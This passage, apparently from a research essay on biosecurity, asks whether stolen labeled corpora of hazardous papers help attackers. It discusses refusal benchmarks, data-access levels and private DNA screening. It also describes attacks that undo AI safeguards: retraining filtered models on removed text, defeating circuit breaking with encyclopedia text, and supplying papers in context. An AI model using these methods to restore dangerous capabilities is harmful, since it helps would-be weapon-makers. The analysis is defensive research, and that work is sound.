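They also compared dangerous knowledge to a puzzle, in which a piece is more hazardous when fewer of the others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find matters most. A labeled corpus could therefore help a reader a great deal if finding the papers was the hard part. If the hard part is something that papers don't contain, such as a practical skill, even perfect labels would help only a little.

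Two historical cases suggest that adversaries get ideas from what others treat as dangerous. Lewis and colleagues cite a historian's account that Japan concluded from the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and a journalist's report that American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own program. Both cases concern the choice of a whole type of weapon, an idea that fits in one sentence, so they are weaker evidence about lists of papers. Japan and Al-Qaeda might also have had the idea anyway.

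Bostrom warned that a clumsy cover-up may lead an adversary to infer that an idea is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues made the same point about public arguments over whether to publish a result. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, described a case in which scientists published their methods and journalists then spelled out what the methods made possible. He thought the coverage spread the hazard efficiently. An expert's label on a technical paper could spread a hazard in the same way.

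### What labels can record

A label that only marks papers as hazardous leaves the reader to find the useful ones. Suppose, to pick an invented number, that 100 of the 24,453 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget corpus would be really useful to someone planning harm. If every paper had the same label, about 1 in 245 would be useful, and a reader who needed a minute for each would take about 408 hours to check them all. A severity grade that singled out the right 100 would cut this to 100 minutes. The grade would save more time than an ordinary reader would spend finding 100 useful papers in the open literature if 1 in 100 papers there were useful.

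Labels can carry much more than a grade. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization in Massachusetts, made a set of 542 questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain how 15 experts with doctorates wrote the questions, and how each question needed agreement among reviewers before going in. They sorted the questions into three sets:

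| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Scientists whose identity and institution the developer has verified |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

"Dual-use research of concern" is the US government's term for useful research that someone could also readily misuse. The Related Biology set includes borderline risky questions so that developers can see whether a model refuses too much.

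Each question in the BioTIER collection is also labeled with its theme, the type of organism or toxin involved, whether that agent is on a government control list, and the presumed skill of the person asking (low, medium or high). The collection contains only questions, so a thief would not get instructions from it. But if documents had the same kinds of label, a novice could use the skill field to skip every paper that was too advanced for him, which a severity grade alone would not let him do.

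Marshall and colleagues evidently think that some labels are sensitive. One theme accounted for over 40% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models tested answered every question on it. The published paper identifies this theme only by a code. Anyone who asked a chatbot about it could discover the weakness by chance, but naming the theme would have told everyone at once where to look. SecureBio shares the full set only on request.

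In their test, models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous questions, depending on the model, and the least restrictive one gave substantive answers to 379 of 398. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, and sorting papers is a different task from answering questions about them. But someone with bad intentions who searches with AI needs only a model willing to help, and the results suggest that refusals would not keep a determined reader from finding one to do the sorting.

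Written reasons are the most informative kind of label. Zabaleta and Lin gave models a few examples of full papers that reviewers had accepted or rejected. Adding a quotation and a one-sentence justification to each example raised the models' average score by 15%, from 0.551 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. The models could apply the reasons to papers outside the examples. A human reader could too, so a thief who stole a few hundred well-explained labels might learn to judge other papers.

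### Levels for biological data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, proposed a formal scale for data about pathogens. Their concern is AI models that learn from biological data, but the scale shows what annotation can add for any user. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
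| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and related organisms | Managed, with a record of each use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approved uses in a secure computing environment |
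| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Prior screening, in a secure computing environment |

Bloomfield and colleagues typically put raw genetic sequences of viruses at level 1. The same sequences with functional annotation, or notes on what particular parts or changes do, can belong at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the virus and the property described. They put annotated data higher because living things are so complex that it is hard to predict how a virus will behave from its sequence alone.

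They call the scale a "set of hypotheses" that needs testing. Some models already predict from unannotated sequences how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If models can learn enough that way, annotation adds less than the scale assumes, and the levels would need revision. The same question arises for labeled papers, because labels become less valuable as readers' tools get better at working out what an unlabeled document is useful for.

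A functional annotation often records a laboratory measurement that may have taken months and that nobody can get by reading the sequence, whereas a hazard label records an opinion that another expert could form by reading the paper. The levels are therefore evidence that annotation *can* raise the sensitivity of data, but weaker evidence that expert labels on published papers usually do. Bloomfield and colleagues also limit their rules to newly created data, so the rules would not cover the old papers in a corpus.

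*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the proposal published in *Science*, recommends that governments keep the restrictions narrow and reassess them regularly. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general call to prevent the use of AI for purposes such as making biological weapons, which Axios described as an endorsement of the framework.

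The main objection concerns outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers what would have happened if the proposed rules had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, and companies were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research they relied on linked changes in the virus to its behavior, which might have placed that research at level 3 or 4. The proposal already called for exceptions during outbreaks. But the blog post argues that a panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, when even a short delay could have done harm.

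This is a good objection to letting a committee decide the exception, but a weaker objection to having levels at all. Governments could set the trigger in advance, for example by having restrictions lift automatically when a new virus begins to spread between people. Bloomfield and colleagues already ask for guaranteed deadlines on decisions and a right of appeal. The objection applies much less to keeping labels on published papers private, because the papers would stay open during an outbreak, and doctors and vaccine makers don't need to know which ones an expert considered useful for weapons.

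### Using a list without revealing it

Companies that make custom DNA face a version of the filter builder's problem. Scientists order genes from them by sending a sequence, and many companies check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. Someone who stole that database could learn which sequences experts worry about and look for ways around the check.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system designed to check a customer's order against the list without revealing either. The system cuts both into short fragments and scrambles each fragment with a hash, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. It then looks for exact matches between the hashes, since identical fragments have identical hashes.

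Hashing alone doesn't keep a list of short fragments secret. DNA has four letters, so there are only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible ten-letter fragments. A thief with a hashed list could hash every possibility on a laptop and see which ones matched. SecureDNA uses longer fragments, but the same attack remains a threat, so its designers added a secret key to the calculation and gave it to separate key servers.

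The DNA company disguises each fragment before sending it to these servers, which apply the key without seeing the fragment. The company then removes the disguise and sends the resulting hash to the database to find out whether it is on the list. The servers also limit how many fragments anyone can submit, so nobody can try every possibility.

Someone who stole the key could get around all this, so the designers split the key into shares. For example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but two cannot. The designers also change the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers between one change and the next.

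The operator of the database never needs to see the list in readable form. A scientist who identifies a new threat can add it without telling the operator or the other contributors. Baum and colleagues acknowledge some leaks. A company learns when its own order matches, and a dishonest operator could publish the hashes or notice which ones tend to match together. The secrecy mostly protects new additions, since much of the list comes from published export controls. In a test on 67 million letters of real orders, the system blocked 0.41% of genes, all closely related to listed hazards. The test measured false alarms, not how many dangerous orders the system would miss.

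An AI developer could use the same method to remove known papers from its training text without holding a readable list of them. The key would matter even more than it does for DNA. Biomedicine has only tens of millions of published papers, so a thief who stole a list hashed without a key could hash every paper and find out which ones were on it. The method would catch only exact copies. SecureDNA computes likely variants of some dangerous sequences in advance, but nobody can list every way of rewording a paper. A filter has to learn from readable examples to recognize a paraphrase, so somebody has to keep those examples.

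## What does the collection add when the user is a machine?

The readers so far have been people, some of whom use AI models to sort the text. Someone could also feed a stolen corpus directly to a model. A developer builds the corpus to identify text that would teach a model a dangerous subject, so that text could teach the subject to a model that lacks it.

One way to use a collection with a model is to continue the model's training on the documents. This usually requires a copy of the model, so this method matters most for models that anyone can download. The other way is to leave the model as it is and give it the relevant documents with each question, as a search tool does.

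### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their own filter by training their models on the forget corpus they had used to build it. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and had already trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The team trained them on the corpus twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the parameters. They made four attempts, using two training methods.

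The filtered models resisted throughout the attack. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, but that was still a lot of text. One pass through the corpus averages about 6,200 tokens per paper, roughly the length of a full article.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites 305 million tokens as the amount needed to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted an attack that stopped at 305 million tokens. The true amount could be larger, or a better attack could succeed with less.

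The team also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This quickly defeated "circuit breaking", a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text, but did not change the filtered models' scores. Someone can therefore undo circuit breaking without any dangerous text, but to undo filtering they need the text that the developer removed, or something like it. Filtering thus gives a collection of that text a new use.

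Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. By the protein study's estimate, one such attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 if the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model.

The attacker would gain little from this model, though. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50% on the weapons-related questions, and they describe their models as less capable than other downloadable ones. Anyone who wanted a model that knew the subject would do better to download a stronger, unfiltered one. A stolen corpus is useful for retraining only when the best available models are filtered. That could happen if most developers adopt filtering, and the corpora behind the filters would then be more valuable to steal.

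### How much text would it take?

Glarou and Jaggi got a very different figure. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the training text of several small models. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens. That equals 16 papers of the average length in the forget corpus, and is about a three-thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used without success.

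The models and filters differed, but the main reason for the gap between the two figures is probably the measure. Knowing how medical papers are written helps a model a great deal in predicting their next word, and it can learn that from a few examples. But to answer a question about a particular fact, it generally has to have seen that fact, and sixteen papers can't contain much of medicine. The larger figure is therefore the better guide for someone who wants a model that knows a subject, while the smaller one shows how quickly a model can learn to sound knowledgeable about it.

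Larger models seem no harder to retrain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the text needed to undo filtering fell from 130,000 tokens to 100,000 as the models grew ninefold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which also used medicine as its test subject, found that larger models needed less retraining text in proportion to their original training.

Filtering does initially hold larger models back more. In that study, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters. They limited retraining to about half a million tokens per model, and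 they expect that an adversary with much more text or computing power could partly restore even a filtered model.

The effect of text quality is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared an expert-chosen corpus with a rough one. O'Brien and colleagues did mix encyclopedia articles into their corpus, and it didn't help the attack. But labels may matter less for training a machine than for guiding a person, because an irrelevant paper wastes a person's time, while training a model on one costs almost nothing. If a rough collection had nine irrelevant papers for every relevant one, training on it would cost $1,000 instead of $100. The irrelevant papers might also make the model learn less well. Even so, labels that save a human reader months of sorting might save someone training a model only a few hundred dollars.

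Labels could still help a model in another way, because an expert's grade might lead it to give a document more weight. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar effect in experiments where models absorbed more from a source when other training text confirmed its claims, although those experiments did not involve hazard labels.

Developers can use the same text for defense. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted training after every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The increase was only threefold in the smallest model, so the benefit may continue to grow with model size. The method requires developers to keep the dangerous documents accessible to the training system for the whole run, which gives a thief more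 opportunities to steal them.

### Where the inference stops

These numbers don't give a safe size for a leaked collection. Even the largest of these language models are tiny by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues measured proxy knowledge, and a model that answers multiple-choice questions about biology can't necessarily help anyone make a weapon. They also point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined adversary could recover.

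Their scores are an imperfect guide even to proxy knowledge. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the questions right. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a stricter version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The models may still have benefited from test-taking tricks. In one experiment, the team had an AI model rewrite the forget corpus with false facts, then trained filtered models on it in the hope of making them more resistant. The false documents often raised their scores, and the team suspects that biology-like text had helped the models guess. Some of the apparent recovery after retraining on real papers could have the same cause.

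The biggest uncertainty concerns much more capable models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that they might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. If so, a few dozen papers might do what thousands could not in the 2025 experiments. Almost anyone can gather a few dozen papers, so a large corpus would lose much of its advantage. But the choice of papers would matter a great deal, and severity grades would become useful to a machine for the same reason they are useful to a novice.

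### Handing over the documents

Filtering offers almost no protection once someone gives the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget corpus and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each, aiming for questions that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Although the filtered models had never learned the subject, they did well when they could see the abstract.

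Circuit breaking worked better here because it stopped models from using the answer even when they were given it. Combining it with filtering therefore covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

The model's job in the test was easy because it was given the right abstract every time. In a real project, someone has to find the right paper among thousands and then often combine it with others. A labeled corpus would help them find it, but so would an ordinary search engine. A model could also explain a technical paper to a novice who found it but may not understand it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model adds little if a search tool can supply the information, because a person could use the tool directly. But the model's help doesn't depend on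 the collection, since it could explain any paper the novice found.

The same weakness has a legitimate use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive documents only for users it trusts. Roland and colleagues instead propose having the model learn each sensitive subject mainly in a separate module, which the company can switch off for most users. In their main experiment, each module learned from about 40 million tokens of labeled text. Both designs would turn the corpus from a by-product of filtering into part of a working service, so more people and systems would need access to it and it would be harder to guard.

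### Models of DNA and proteins

Leaving viral data out of the training data for genetic and protein sequence models has proved a fragile protection. The protein study found that further training on the kind of data left out restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, although the cost rose with model size. Wei, Siegel and Henderson reached a similar conclusion about a DNA model in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, and found that the filtered model already contained some of the information that filtering was meant to keep out. They also caution that the model's predictions are too modest and unreliable to weaponize easily.

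Bloomfield and colleagues, who proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, argue that controlling the data needed for retraining would make the open release of such models less worrying. The protein study partly supports this argument, because its models depended heavily on data about the particular viruses. Wei and colleagues' result counts against it, because data controls can't remove what a model has inferred from permitted data. Neither study measured anyone's ability to cause harm.

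A new collection of protein sequences probably adds less than a new collection of prose. The protein study left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, on the grounds that most of the relevant ones are already public. Biologists have also sorted them by virus. A collection of functional annotations would add more.

### When nobody has gathered anything

Suppose instead that no collection exists and a developer has deleted every document that states some dangerous fact. The remaining documents may still contain hints. If a model can combine those hints during training, it will learn the fact anyway.

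Treutlein and colleagues tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a made-up name, such as "City 50337". In principle, one distance puts the unknown place on a circle around the known city, a second leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third picks one of them. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer. When the team later asked the model to name the unknown city, without showing it any of the distances, it was right 56% of the time. It could also use what it had worked out, for example to choose the food that people eat there.

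This is the inference problem database designers described, with A and B in the training text and the model supplying C. The other experiments used different kinds of hints. After training on single coin flips, models could give some indication of how biased a coin was. After training on pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6, they could often state the rule connecting them, here to divide by 3 and round down. They were much worse at combining two such rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team gave to both.

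The conditions were very favorable. The models saw about 5,000 statements about each unknown city, with no irrelevant text in between, whereas hints about a real secret would be rare and scattered among millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Their models also did worse when the team put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them. But the team did not let the models reason step by step before answering, as a person would and as many models now do, so the result is weak evidence that training is the more dangerous route. A model that can search, take notes and reason in writing doesn't have to make the inference silently during training.

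Later work has found that models can pick up a wider range of things in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the research back to a 2023 experiment in which a model read that a fictional chatbot speaks German, then answered in German when asked to play that chatbot. It also describes a 2025 study in which models trained to choose risky options sometimes described themselves as risky, although no training example said so. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained models on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned left or right. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Training on questions about music, with answers that favored country music, for instance, had a similar effect.

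Graham and colleagues' result is weak evidence that models can reconstruct a technical method, because it is about attitudes, which a model can adopt without learning anything new about the world. But it does show that a reviewer who approves training examples one at a time can miss their combined effect on the model.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found an important limit on how reliably models connect facts. They taught new facts to five language models and concluded that a single mechanism produced both the correct inferences and the false ones. The models linked ideas that had appeared together, even when they were unrelated. A model that connects related facts will therefore also connect unrelated ones, and a novice can't easily tell the difference. Someone who spent months on a false inference would have been better off with a paper that stated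 the method plainly, or with an expert's confirmation that it works.

### Have filtered models worked out what was missing?

The filtered models help show whether AI can reconstruct a subject from the text that remains after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on hundreds of billions of tokens, with only the flagged documents removed. If the remaining text contained enough hints and the models could combine them, they should have scored above chance, but on the stricter version of the test they did no better than guessing. The medical models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

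This is better evidence about ordinary training than the city experiment, because nobody arranged the hints to help the models. It has two weaknesses. The filters removed much harmless text on nearby subjects, and probably many of the hints with it, so a more precise filter might leave more hints behind. The models were also small. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is mildly reassuring, since it would tend to narrow if larger models were filling in the missing subject by themselves. But the gap can widen even while filtered models improve, if unfiltered models improve faster. In the protein study, filtered models also improved with size on one test of viral proteins, by about a third as much as unfiltered ones, so they were getting some help from related data.

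### If models can join the pieces themselves

A model that could assemble a dangerous method from scattered papers would make those papers more dangerous. Compiling them into a labeled collection would then add less risk, because the model could assemble the method without it.

In an invented example, a weak model can complete 10% of a harmful task using scattered papers and 40% using a corpus, so the corpus adds 30 percentage points. A stronger model might complete 70% with scattered papers and 75% with the corpus, which then adds only 5 points. The developer could truthfully say that its corpus added little risk, and there would be less reason to steal it, but the overall danger would be much greater.

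As models improve, the collection's contribution could rise before it falls. A model that is good at using documents but poor at finding all of them, like the research agents that missed most of the relevant papers, might gain more from the collection than a weaker model that could do little with it. Measuring the contribution would require running the same model with and without the collection, and repeating the test for each new generation of models.

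A developer who wanted to keep such a model ignorant would also have to change how it filters. Removing every document that states a dangerous fact would no longer be enough, because harmless documents could imply it. The keystone principle suggests withholding at least one piece that the inference can't do without. A developer can do this even with papers published long ago, because it chooses what its model reads in training. (A search tool could still bring the missing piece back.)

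However, to choose the right piece, someone would have to work out which harmless papers are dangerous together and record the answer. Today's labels mostly describe single documents. A list of dangerous combinations would be the kind of secret the mosaic theory describes, and it might exist nowhere else.

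## How far does text alone take someone who lacks laboratory skill?

Weapons programs rarely fail for lack of documents, which is the best reason to think that a labeled corpus adds little risk. A corpus can help someone find and choose papers, but it can't help them keep cells alive or hold a team together through two years of failed attempts. If most people fail at those things, saving them a few weeks of searching adds very little to their chance of success.

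In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists what a country would need to make nuclear weapons: nuclear material, scientists, processing plants, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. The list does not include documents, though he calls it incomplete.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

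Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey. A person can read a full account of how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. The idea entered arguments about weapons largely through a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and share it in documents. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it mostly has to pass from person to person. In a newspaper article also published in 1995, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists argued that the world could in a sense uninvent the bomb, because the practical skills behind it could die out.

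The early history of nuclear weapons partly supports the view that text alone is not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test a bomb until 1949. Britain had scientists who had helped to build the American bomb, and it still did not test one until 1952. Both countries were also short of uranium and money after the war, so missing skill can't explain all of the delay.

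Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study biological weapons programs, think that tacit knowledge matters at least as much in biology, because living things respond unpredictably to small differences in handling. Both have written about a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The government moved anthrax production there after a 1979 leak from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The new plant had written procedures from the older program, a large budget and experienced staff from older plants, but it still needed several years to get production working.

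A small group with stolen papers would have none of the other advantages. But the Soviet government wanted production on a military scale, so the plant's troubles are weaker evidence about someone who would settle for producing far less.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a program depends on how well its members pass knowledge to one another, which secrecy makes difficult. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies this argument to AI. A labeled corpus supplies only explicit knowledge, and the article contends that analysts overrate such knowledge and underrate the work of joining all the stages of development in a lasting organization.

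### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how far open literature could take a small country toward designing a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has posted the experiment's surviving records.

The laboratory gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but read only unclassified material. They needed security clearances anyway, because the law made any weapon design secret from the moment they thought of it. Their managers had planned for one year, but the final draft came in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

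The committee that supervised the participants communicated with them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The laboratory evidently thought that even a hint of confirmation, which an expert's label can also give, could spoil the experiment.

The project ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built or tested the physicists' design. According to the Nuclear Museum, two critics at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reported that the laboratory's detailed calculations, made with programs the young physicists did not have, disagreed with the physicists' calculations. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders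 can't tell how serious the disagreement was. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, the subject of Morland's article, without test explosions.

Using the library, these men completed only the design, a difficult but small part of the job. The laboratory deliberately left engineering and manufacturing out of the exercise. According to estimates in an appendix, a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then several hundred employees and about $10 million a year to run them, to produce five to ten weapons annually. With a staff of 300, one year of operation would take a hundred times as much labor as the whole design.

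When officials asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested they could not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also doubted that anyone could convey the secret of the bomb "on a few pieces of paper", because understanding is much harder to transfer than facts. The experiment is partly evidence against that view, since the three had no weapons designer to teach them and still rebuilt enough understanding from public text to satisfy Frank.

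When the Department of Energy reviewed the records decades later, its reviewers removed every bibliography entry for the open publications that the physicists had consulted. They evidently thought a list of public works was still worth hiding because successful designers had used it. They may have been too cautious, and the National Security Archive has appealed against some of their other cuts, but this is a close official precedent for treating a selection of papers as sensitive when the papers themselves are not.

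Biological weapons do not require any material as scarce as plutonium. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biologists use widely available equipment and self-replicating organisms, so lack of skill is one of the main barriers. The argument that text alone is not enough therefore depends heavily, in biology, on how hard the skill is to acquire.

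### How long does the skill take to learn?

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use one term for skills of very different difficulty. Writing for SecureBio with several colleagues, they estimate how long a beginner would need for each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
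| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills that many people have. American colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and thousands of students enter an annual genetic engineering competition. Most of these people had teachers, though, so the numbers don't show that people can learn the skills from text alone.

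Based on these numbers, the barrier seems to protect against some people much better than others. A trained biologist who has never worked on dangerous viruses already has laboratory skill and knows what a healthy culture looks like. He may lack knowledge of a specialized literature, which a labeled corpus could give him. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly suggests that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The tacit knowledge argument is therefore weakest for the people best able to use the papers.

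Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may give a false sense of security. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb. His success shows that an individual can do such work, but not how many others tried and gave up. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to work with living things.

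### Novices at the bench

If written advice could replace practice, AI models should already have turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models also help novices with work on paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory procedures. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

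Laboratory results are much less dramatic. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes and the other group had either two or three, because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Experts stepped in when participants got stuck, so the study can't show how far anyone would have got alone.

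Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. They registered their main measure of success in advance so that they couldn't choose a more flattering one afterwards. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

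The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The smaller measures mostly favored AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

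The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of 2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

The group without AI offers the most direct evidence of how far text takes a novice. Using the public web, more than half learned to grow human cells, which surprised the team because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. Only about 1 in 15 completed all three core tasks. The novices also had video, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. Someone with only a corpus of papers would lack video demonstrations.

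Those rates could overstate or understate how often a beginner would succeed outside the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make real work harder. But they had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could practice for much longer. Neither group received a set of documents chosen by experts, so the trial did not measure what curation adds for a beginner.

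### Clumsy hands or wrong advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to check whether missing manual skill explained the low success rates. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join, and by what method, before doing anything by hand. That planning can be done entirely on a computer.

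Rodriguez and colleagues found that of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis had instead counted the 12 successes against the 56 people who requested the right pieces, and the resulting rate of 21% made the handwork look like the obstacle. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used them. The models had often given them wrong advice.

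The figures split the problem into two parts:

chance of success = chance of having the right plan × chance of carrying it out

Here that is 48% × 41%, or about 20%. If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at the handwork at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis seriously weakens the case for citing the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the main barrier.

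A labeled corpus would not necessarily have helped the participants, because they needed an answer about the particular materials in front of them, and no published paper contains that. A corpus might have taught them the general method, but a good tutor would have been more useful.

### Tutors and robots

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Institute gave no sample sizes or success rates, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in their cell-growing task.

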